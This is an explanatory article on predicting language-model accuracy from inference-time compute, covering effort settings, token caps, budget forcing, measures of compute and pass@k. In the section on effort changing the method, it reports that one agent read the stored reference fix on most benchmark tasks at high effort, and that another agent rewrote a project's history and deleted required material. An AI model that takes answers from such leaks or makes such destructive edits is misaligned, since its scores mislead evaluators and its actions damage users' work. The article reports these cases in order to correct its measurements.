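# Predicting language-model accuracy from inference-time compute

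## What is predicted, and from what

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model runs again for each token, so a long response takes more computation than a short one. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it uses to answer is called inference-time compute, or "test-time compute" in many papers. Researchers measure it in tokens, calls to the model, dollars or arithmetic operations. On many kinds of question, a model gets more answers right when it uses more compute. The gain is often regular enough that people can fit a curve to it and predict accuracy at amounts of compute they have not tried.

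Much of the interest concerns reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. Customers pay for the tokens in this trace even if they can't see them, as OpenAI's programming guide *Reasoning models* explains for its own models. In an example from a post on OpenAI's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billable output tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $20 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, 3,300 tokens would cost 6.6 cents, including 6 cents for reasoning.

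There are two common ways to control how many tokens a model uses. A token budget sets the maximum for one task. An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, is a looser control; Anthropic describes its own as a trade-off between thoroughness and token efficiency. Models often use far fewer tokens than their budget allows. Yang and colleagues allowed 131,072 tokens for a single answer to a mathematics problem. One of their models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost about five cents per problem at $1.20 per million output tokens, which implies that it used about 42,000 tokens, or about a third of the budget.

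The predicted quantity is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to mark each answer, such as a reference solution or a suite of software tests. The score is typically accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Serial compute extends a single attempt, letting the model reason further, check its work or revise a draft. Parallel compute is used for several independent attempts at the same task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a long run gives the model room to explore and repair mistakes, while several shorter runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

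If a model misreads the problem at the start of a single long attempt, it can recover only by correcting the error along the way. With parallel attempts, a misreading in one does not affect the others, but one answer must then be chosen. A majority vote works when answers are short and comparable, and programs can be run against tests. Otherwise, a second model, or the same one again, has to score the answers. Mixed methods score partial solutions and allocate further compute only to the promising ones.

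### Scaling laws, and how they reached inference

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates performance to a resource. The well-established ones relate a model's loss, roughly its error in predicting text, to the compute used to train it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that these laws have held over many orders of magnitude and give developers the confidence to invest heavily in training.

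A developer pays for training compute once, however many people use the model, whereas inference-time compute costs money for every question. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and then answers a billion questions. Training then costs one cent per question. If each answer also costs one cent to produce, doubling the reasoning adds $10 million, as much as the whole training run, and adds another $10 million for the next billion questions.

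Three publications in the summer and autumn of 2024 examined compute used at inference. In July, Brown and colleagues studied the simplest parallel method, repeated sampling. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves (also called pass@k, for k samples). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Coverage rose smoothly enough for them to fit a formula, and they suggested that inference has its own scaling laws, though less exact than those for training. However, coverage translates into accuracy only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct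 from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy with the best ordinary selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (August 2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how best to divide a given inference budget. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each in 2,048 tries. On easy problems, using the whole budget for successive revisions worked best. Harder problems did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, and on the hardest almost nothing helped. Choosing the method by difficulty matched or beat the standard approach (draw many samples and keep the one a scoring model rates highest) with up to four times less compute. This figure somewhat overstates the saving because it excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty.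 Snell and colleagues also compared giving the smaller model extra inference compute with using a model about 14 times larger. Extra inference was often more effective when the smaller model already had some success and would answer few questions relative to the size of its training run. For hard questions under heavy use, the larger model did better. A later paper, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), considers the same trade-off and optimises the training budget and the number of samples together.

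Then, on 12 September, came the picture that most people remember. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the reasoning model o1 with two scatter plots of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam. One plot had training compute along the bottom and the other had test-time compute, both on logarithmic scales, and in both the dots climbed steadily. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of puzzle tests for AI, spelled out what a straight line on such an axis means: compute has to grow exponentially for accuracy to grow linearly. In symbols,

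$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log C,$$

where $C$ is compute and $a$ and $b$ are constants to be estimated. If going from one unit of compute to two adds five points, going from 64 units to 128 also adds five. The line cannot go on for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%. It is expensive to follow, too: on ARC Prize's 400 public tasks o1 took 70 hours, against 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

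OpenAI's plot showed accuracy with a single answer per problem. The same announcement separately reported accuracy with parallel compute. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

### Three relations that look alike

"Accuracy rises with compute" can describe at least three different comparisons, which may give different results. In an invented example, a model takes a test of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, once at low effort and once at high effort.

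| Setting | 50 easy questions | 50 hard questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 45 right, 1,000 tokens each | 10 right, 4,000 tokens each | 55 right, 2,500 tokens on average |
| High effort | 47 right, 2,000 tokens each | 20 right, 10,000 tokens each | 67 right, 6,000 tokens on average |

Between the two rows, the same model's accuracy on the same questions rises from 55% to 67% with more compute. The graph of accuracy against compute budget is called the compute curve.

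Within the low-effort row, short responses are right 90% of the time and long ones 20%. At high effort the figures are 94% and 40%. Accuracy is higher at high effort, but within each setting long responses are right less often because they tend to come from hard questions, which the model is more likely to get wrong. Using a straight line through the two low-effort points to predict the effect of raising the average length to 6,000 tokens would give an accuracy below zero.

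The remaining comparison is across models or tasks. Suppose a second, better model takes the same test at low effort and answers 75 questions correctly, using 1,500 tokens per question. Of the two models, the one that used more tokens was less accurate, but this is not evidence that either model would do worse with a larger budget.

Real models have shown a pattern much like the one in the invented table. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on 4,428 olympiad-level problems at medium and high effort. High effort raised accuracy by about four points and used more than twice as many reasoning tokens, yet within each setting the longer responses were less often right. Difficulty may not fully explain this decline, because it persisted among problems of the same difficulty tier. Ballon and colleagues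 leave open whether models reason longer on problems they cannot solve, or whether a longer chain has more chances to go wrong. But the study used only four tiers, and problems within a tier still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. Snell and colleagues found, on another set of problems, that difficulty measured by the model's own success rate was a better guide to the value of extra compute than human labels.

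In the same study, o1-mini and the newer o3-mini (at medium effort) used almost the same number of reasoning tokens on the problems they solved, but o3-mini solved more problems. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) plots each model's average response length against its accuracy on problems about formal languages, and for many of the models longer responses went with lower accuracy. Differences in training alone can produce such patterns. *LLM Complexity* (2026) compares tasks more carefully, by measuring a whole curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget for each task. It normalises the area under the curve and subtracts it from one, so tasks that need a larger budget for high accuracy get a higher number.

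Only the compute curve directly answers the question of what a larger budget would do. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define it as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\xi}\left[\,U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\,\right].$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $x$ is a task from the benchmark, and $\hat{o}_B$ is the output that the whole procedure returns within that budget. $U_x$ is the score for that output, commonly 1 for right and 0 for wrong. $\xi$ is the randomness in how the model picks tokens, which means it may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. $G(B)$ is the average score over tasks and over $\xi$.

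The definition does not require $G$ to rise, and $G$ depends on the procedure as well as the model. Yang and colleagues gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems. In one arrangement, the model wrote three programs and then judged them itself, with up to four times the budget of a single answer. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points on average. Much of the loss occurred because the judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues replayed the same runs and kept the first available program in those cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points with the same compute. A compute curve therefore means little without its protocol, which specifies how the model may spend the budget, what feedback it gets and how it settles on a final answer.

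### Who wants the prediction

Evaluators want to predict accuracy at high token budgets because the most informative runs are the most expensive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models with ceilings of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, far above the usual limits, to see whether accuracy had levelled off or was still rising. Their version of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, had 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and a ceiling of 30 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the ceiling, testing one model under one set of conditions would use 15 billion tokens. Even if all of them were billed at Opus 5.5's input rate of $4 per million, which is lower than its output rate, the test would cost $60,000 before discounts. But stopping early can underestimate what a model can do. AISI found that about 8% of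 the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It is now developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, partly because an underestimate can mislead decisions about risk.

Developers who build products on a model face a more everyday version of the problem, because they must pick a budget or an effort setting before the questions arrive. Anthropic's *The thinking lever* (2026), a session for programmers, describes this as a tradeoff among cost, delay and quality. Users who pay by the token face the same choice, and they may be able to switch models instead of buying more compute. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 76.7% of problems right at 5.1 cents each. With three attempts and a judging stage, it reached 86.7% at 17.6 cents. Opus 5.5, answering once, scored 95% for 10.3 cents. On programming,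 the order reversed. Flash answering once scored 99% for 1.3 cents, and Opus scored 93% for 2.8 cents.

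## Choosing a measure of compute and varying it

Researchers measure inference-time compute in tokens, model calls, dollars, arithmetic operations or elapsed time. A token count may include only the tokens the model writes, or also those it reads. When a model answers each question in one response, these measures mostly rise together, and any of them can serve as the horizontal axis of a compute curve. They diverge when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line over many turns. Each turn is a new call in which the model reads the whole history of the task again, so an agent can read far more tokens than it writes. Providers cache the results of processing earlier text and charge less for that text than for new input.

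Suppose two models each solve 60% of the same coding tasks. Model A reasons at length and makes few calls, while model B writes little and makes many. Per task, A takes in 20,000 uncached input tokens and 30,000 cached ones, and B takes in 40,000 and 800,000. Both models cost $2 per million uncached input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A uses 10 billion parameters for each token it processes and generates 100 tokens a second, while B uses 40 billion and generates 50. A common approximation of compute counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token not read from the cache.

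| Measure, per task | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 15,000 | B |
| Total tokens | 90,000 | 855,000 | A |
| Calls | 4 | 30 | A |
| Dollars | 0.45 | 0.39 | B |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.2 quadrillion | 4.4 quadrillion | A |
| Seconds spent writing | 400 | 300 | B |

On a chart with output tokens along the bottom, B reaches 60% with less compute. With total tokens along the bottom, A does.

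Real agents show gaps of this size. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At low effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill, while cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the bill. A chart in total tokens would therefore mostly show how often the model reread its history. Arithmetic operations are a closer measure of what the hardware does, but outsiders can rarely count them for a closed model. Even for an open model, they can't be calculated from the token count alone. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

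Buyers care about dollars, but prices change, and the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 336 pairings of models and tasks, in which the model with the lower list price cost more about a third of the time.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for the answer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) priced a user's waiting time at the average American hourly wage, $33.54. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at the highest setting they tested, this raised the cost of a software task from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is often untrue. Measuring compute by time also favors parallel compute, because several agents can use tokens at once. DeepSeek-AI gave one agent or a team of agents the same deadline on ProgramBench, a programming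 benchmark. At eight hours, the team's runs succeeded 30.0% of the time and the single agent's 20.4%, but the comparison could look quite different if charted by tokens.

### How the unit changes the slope

For someone fitting a curve, some of these choices are harmless. If a new unit is a constant multiple of the old one, $C' = kC$, then

$$a + b\log C = (a - b\log k) + b\log C'.$$

The constant changes but the slope $b$ does not. Converting output tokens to dollars at a fixed price is a change of this kind.

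In agents, total tokens grow faster than output tokens because the model rereads the history at each call. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Over 10 calls the model reads 0 + 1,000 + … + 9,000 = 45,000 tokens, and over 20 calls it reads 190,000. Doubling the output therefore makes the input about four times as large. If accuracy rises by six points, the slope is six points per doubling of output tokens but only about three per doubling of total tokens. Sun and colleagues recorded something close to this for GPT-5.6-sol on software tasks. Between low and extra-high effort, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the charge for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

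### The cap and the tokens used

A token budget only caps the number of tokens a model can use, so plotting accuracy against the budget can mislead. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 school-level word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. Raising the cap from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 increased average use from 290.4 tokens to 293.3. Seven answers changed, and accuracy went from 93.25% to 93.18%. Because the model used only 1% more compute, the experiment doesn't show what four times as much reasoning would do. Plotted against the cap, though, the results look like a plateau across two doublings of compute.

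Training can produce the same gap at far larger caps. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. During training they cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens and gave unfinished ones no reward. On AIME with a cap of about 64,000 tokens, the original model used 27,320 tokens on average and the trained one used 4,970. The trained model was 30.2 points less accurate than the original with that cap, but 34.8 points more accurate with a 4,000-token cap. This reversal appeared in all 18 of their mathematics training runs, which covered three model families.

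### Cutting a trace short or prolonging it

To draw a compute curve, a researcher has to make the same model use different amounts of compute, and every method also changes something else. The simplest method is to lower the token cap until it cuts off some responses, but the score then depends partly on whether the model finishes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, a cap of about 4,000 tokens cut off 96% of the original Qwen3.5-4B's responses.

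A gentler method is to stop the reasoning at the cap and ask for an answer. The researcher keeps the trace so far, inserts the marker that normally ends it, adds a cue such as "Final Answer:" and allows a few more tokens. When Zavidnyi and colleagues used this method at the same 4,000-token cap, accuracy rose by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond but only 8.9 on AIME, presumably because partial reasoning is more useful for choosing among four options than for solving a competition problem. The two methods produce very different curves from the same model and nearly the same number of tokens.

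Forcing an early answer introduces its own bias, because it interrupts a model that might have reasoned differently if given the limit in advance. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, forced early answers from four models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy rose with the cap on reasoning length for all four, including two that had no training on long reasoning traces. Wu attributes this to problems needing solutions of different lengths, so that each reduction in the cap makes a few more answers wrong. The highest point on such a curve is the model's ordinary accuracy. The curve may therefore predict well between the caps tested, but it gives no reason to expect gains from more reasoning than the model does unprompted.

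To go past that point, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called budget forcing. It includes the early stop just described but is better known for lengthening traces. When the model is about to end its trace, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Tarunokusumo and Cunha, 2025) gives an example with the sum 2 + 3 × (4 − 2). The model first adds 2 and 3 and gets 10. After "Wait", it generates text identifying the order-of-operations error, starts again and gets 8.

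Muennighoff and colleagues applied the method to s1-32B, a model they had made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or two more of the exam's 30 problems. It levelled off at six extensions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Wu examined the published s1 outputs and found that the score went up and down after the fourth "Wait" because the answer to one problem kept changing. In repeated runs with four other models, two extensions raised the score by 0 to 3.3 points, and 70% to 99% of the answers stayed the same after the first extension. Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried "Wait" on their trained model, up to four times per response, which used about 2,600 more tokens and gained nothing on AIME at the 64,000-token cap. Forced extensions add compute, but much of it goes into repetition, so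 a flat curve under this method does not show that better-directed reasoning wouldn't help.

Muennighoff and colleagues also proposed a number to summarise how well a method converts compute into accuracy. If $f(C)$ is accuracy at compute $C$ and the tests cover $n$ amounts, $C_1 < C_2 < \dots < C_n$, their scaling score $S$ is the average slope over all pairs:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{f(C_j)-f(C_i)}{C_j-C_i}.$$

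This score is a poor basis for prediction because it averages slopes per token, and the slope usually changes as the budget grows. For example, a hypothetical model with accuracies of 30%, 40% and 50% at 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens has slopes of 10, 1.7 and 2.9 points per thousand tokens across the three pairs of budgets. The score is their average, 4.8, but the model gained only 1.7 points per thousand tokens between the two larger budgets. A model can also score higher because it is wordy. Tarunokusumo and Cunha tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters before and after training on long traces. The trained version had the steeper slope, but it also ran out of tokens in 75% to 85% of its responses, so part of its gain from extra tokens came from being able to finish.

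Telling the model how long to reason is even less reliable. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to 256 tokens, and it used 433 on average. With a target of 1,024 it used 735, and accuracy barely changed.

### How models learn an effort setting

Developers have found that training the control into the model works better. Most current reasoning models have an effort setting, but the methods behind it vary. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss learned to follow keywords in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the trace. Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that exceed a token budget for each problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a numerical effort input combined with a penalty proportional to length.

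DeepSeek-AI gives the fullest account. The instructions to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contain an effort value $b$ from 1 to 100. During training, the model writes several responses to each problem at each of a few effort values. Each response earns a reward for success, minus a deduction for length. For a response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens, the deduction is $k(b)\,\ell/L$, up to a maximum, where $L$ is a reference length and

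$$k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}.$$

Here $b_{\min}$ is the lowest effort value used in training, $k_0$ is the penalty on length at that value, and $\tau$ controls how fast the penalty falls as effort increases. The training procedure compares a response only with others to the same problem at the same effort value. At low effort, a short correct response earns much more reward than a long correct one. At high effort the difference is small, so the model can reason at length without losing much reward.

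The exponential form comes from a simple argument about when to stop. Let $p(\ell)$ be the chance of solving a problem after $\ell$ tokens. Another token is worth its price as long as it raises that chance by more than $k(b)/L$. Suppose the benefit of each further token shrinks exponentially, so that $p'(\ell) = \alpha e^{-\ell/s}$ for some constants $\alpha$ and $s$. Setting the benefit equal to the price and taking logarithms gives the best length:

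$$\ell^*(b) = \text{constant} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,b.$$

Equal steps in effort should then add equal numbers of tokens. The finished model does not follow this closely. DeepSeek-AI found that effort 100 uses roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens as effort 25. On a straight line between those points, effort 60 would use about two-thirds of the maximum, but they report that efforts from 60 to 80 all use less than half. Anyone fitting a curve should therefore plot measured tokens on the horizontal axis and treat the effort value as a label. The names customers see are even less informative. DeepSeek's "low" is effort 50, and the lowest reasoning setting of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is called "high".

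### What happens when effort goes up

Sun and colleagues made the broadest comparison of effort settings so far. They tested eight models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks and instructions the same and changed only the effort setting.

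In two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a model answers each question in a single response. The models attempted each of the 30 AIME problems ten times and each GPQA Diamond question four times. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, test agents, and each model attempted each task once at each setting. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the sample from SWE-Bench Pro has 44 software problems.

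Average accuracy usually rose with effort, though the effect differed between models. GPT-5.6-luna went from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at extra-high ("xhigh") on AIME, and from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench. But the study is mainly interested in individual tasks, and models sometimes failed at a higher setting on tasks they had solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at its highest setting on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. Between high and xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. A model can also lose tasks when its total rises. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but it failed all four medium attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

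Sun and colleagues caution that single runs produce such reversals by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the first and fail at the second 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Over 89 such tasks, about 14 would be lost at the second setting and about 14 gained, even though effort made no difference. GPT-5.6-sol's results changed on 13 tasks, with eight lost and five gained. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly more than half the time, so the drop from 76 to 73 is not evidence that xhigh is worse.

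As a check, Sun and colleagues analysed published results for five of their models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer software tasks, with four runs per task at each setting. They now counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Every step up in effort still lost at least one task for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, going from 90 solved tasks to 85. This test does not remove chance either, because a task with a one-in-four chance of success per run at both settings would count as lost about 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues say that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they do not claim that effort made any particular task harder. The data support only the more modest conclusion that a single run at higher effort is not guaranteed to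 solve every task that a lower setting would have solved.

The evidence on cost is firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not have improved its success, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by only about 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. A higher setting seems to make the model do more on every task, rather than just allow it to do more on hard ones. Switching reasoning off did not always save money. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest after a failure was cheaper, but this requires an outside check on whether the first attempt worked.

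### When effort changes the method

Higher effort also changed what the agents did. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's stored history can contain its developers' eventual fix. GPT-5.6-sol read this reference fix on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tasks again.

| GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
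|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Corrected version | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points in the original version and stays flat in the corrected one. With 44 tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so there could be a real gain that the corrected results don't show. But anyone who fitted a curve to the original results would have attributed to reasoning an improvement that came at least partly from looking up the answer, and the curve would have failed on any benchmark without an answer to find. At their highest settings, the other seven models also scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version.

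Agents also checked their own work more often at higher effort, as Sun and colleagues found by using a language model to label the steps of a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. More checking did not always help, because an agent can check the wrong thing. On a task that involved cleaning secret data out of a project, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history, which deleted something the test required it to keep.

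A benchmark's rules can add a hidden cap on compute. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct fix counts as a failure if the run costs more than $5, and Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task. High-effort runs take longer and cost more, so they are more likely to hit these limits. A fall in accuracy at the top effort setting may therefore result from the limit rather than from worse reasoning.

### Smooth curves and rough ones

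DeepSeek-AI reports much more regular results for its own model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives accuracy at effort values from 25 to 100 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and factual knowledge. Average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, and no benchmark had lower accuracy at 100 than at 25. Most of the gain came before effort reached the top of the range. Response length also rose predictably, by a factor of 2 to 3.1 on every benchmark. On AIME 2026, the average response grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400.

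The average gain over the eight benchmarks was 9.2 points, but gains varied widely between them. Accuracy on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, while accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.3 points. MathArena Apex alone accounted for 40.3 of the 73.6 points gained in total, so a curve fitted to the average would describe hardly any of the eight benchmarks well.

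Accuracy rose less smoothly with effort on coding tasks. DeepSeek-AI ran the model on two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, using three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions and pass messages back and forth. Output tokens rose with effort in all six combinations of benchmark and scaffold. Accuracy also rose overall, but in most combinations it levelled off or dipped at intermediate effort settings, and DeepSeek-AI describes the link between effort and accuracy across the scaffolds as weak. The choice of scaffold affected accuracy about as much as effort did. On DeepSWE, raising effort from 25 to 100 with one scaffold increased accuracy from 66.0% to 74.2%, while at effort 100 accuracy ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% across the scaffolds.

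These results can be reconciled with those of Sun and colleagues. In both studies, accuracy usually rises fairly smoothly with effort on single-response questions and more irregularly on agent tasks. DeepSeek-AI reports averages over whole benchmarks, which can rise smoothly even when many individual results change, because gains and losses cancel. Sun and colleagues were looking for those losses. For agents, even the average may not be smooth. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a video game, compared high and maximum effort for three models and found no consistent improvement in accuracy, though the runs came from separate batches and were not a controlled comparison.

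### What a sweep must record

A sweep is a set of runs of the same model on the same tasks at several levels of compute. To be useful for fitting, it needs a record of both the compute allowed and the compute used. Verma recommends reporting four things with every score: the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap, and the stopping rules. The share is especially important because it helps distinguish a model that finished its responses from one that was cut off. If the model has an effort setting, the record should include both the setting and the resulting length. *Beam Model Technical Report* plots accuracy against each of them side by side. *The Price of Thinking* points out that effort and thinking can be separate fields in a request, so "low" in a log may not show whether reasoning was switched on.

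For agents, the log should list fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately for each call, along with the time taken. Readers can then convert to another measure of compute or recalculate the cost when prices change, which they can't do from a dollar total alone. The log also has to identify the scaffold, time and spending limits, internet access and exact wording of the tasks. Wording can matter as much as effort. In one task from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a model given the original problem report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. When the researchers rewrote the report in more structured forms, success averaged 99.6%, which left almost no room for more effort to improve it.

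An evaluation should record the result of every run on every task, not only the average. Since all settings share the same tasks, comparing them task by task gives a more precise estimate of their differences than comparing two averages. Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. With one run on each of 89 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, as large as the whole effect of effort on DeepSWE in DeepSeek-AI's tests.

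Finally, the sweep needs enough levels of compute. The formula $a + b\log C$ has two unknowns, so it fits any two points exactly, and two points can't test it. GLM-5.2 has only two reasoning settings and Kimi K3 has three. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six for each size of GPT-5.6. That is enough to fit a line and hold back a point or two for testing, but too few to do the same for many of the more complicated curves. A numerical setting like DeepSeek's allows as many levels as the researcher has the budget to run, provided the researcher runs the model directly instead of through the three presets that DeepSeek sells.

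## Predicting success over repeated attempts

Effort settings offer only a few levels of compute. Repeated attempts offer as many as a researcher can pay for, and simple probability describes what each one should add. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

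$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, this is 40% for 10 attempts and 99.4% for 100. For a benchmark of $m$ problems, pass@k (or coverage) is the average over the problems, each with its own success rate $p_i$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

### Estimating pass@k from samples

A problem's true success rate $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n$ samples and count the $c$ correct ones. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the pass@k formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, if $p = 0.5$, pass@2 is 75%. Two samples contain zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

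*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced an estimator without this bias:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples, chosen from the $n$, that contain only failures. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, 56 of the 252 sets of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 77.8%. In the two-sample example, the estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, and the average weighted by probability is the correct 75%.

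The estimator works only up to $k = n$, because it needs $k$ different samples from the $n$ collected. Measuring pass@10,000 directly on 128 problems therefore takes 1.28 million responses. Predicting pass@$k$ for $k > n$ requires an assumption about how success rates vary across problems.

### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues fitted their coverage curves with the formula

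$$\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a k^{b}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{coverage} \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are both negative for a curve that rises towards 100%. When coverage is high, minus its logarithm is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so the formula makes that share fall as a power of $k$. With $b = -0.5$, for example, quadrupling the number of attempts halves it. The formula described most of their curves for mathematics and code, though not all. Llama-3-8B-Instruct departed from it clearly on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems that require formal proofs. The eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in CodeContests in 10,000 attempts each, which left no curve to fit.

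Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is surprising here. The failure rate on any single problem is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power of $k$. In the Pythia models' attempts at 128 competition problems from MATH, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the average over the same problems followed a power law.

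Their explanation is that the problems differ in difficulty. The easy ones are soon solved, so after many attempts almost all the unsolved problems have success rates close to zero. The chance of failing each of these still falls exponentially with the number of attempts $k$, but very slowly. If there are enough of them, and their success rates are distributed in the right way, their combined failure rate falls as a power of $k$.

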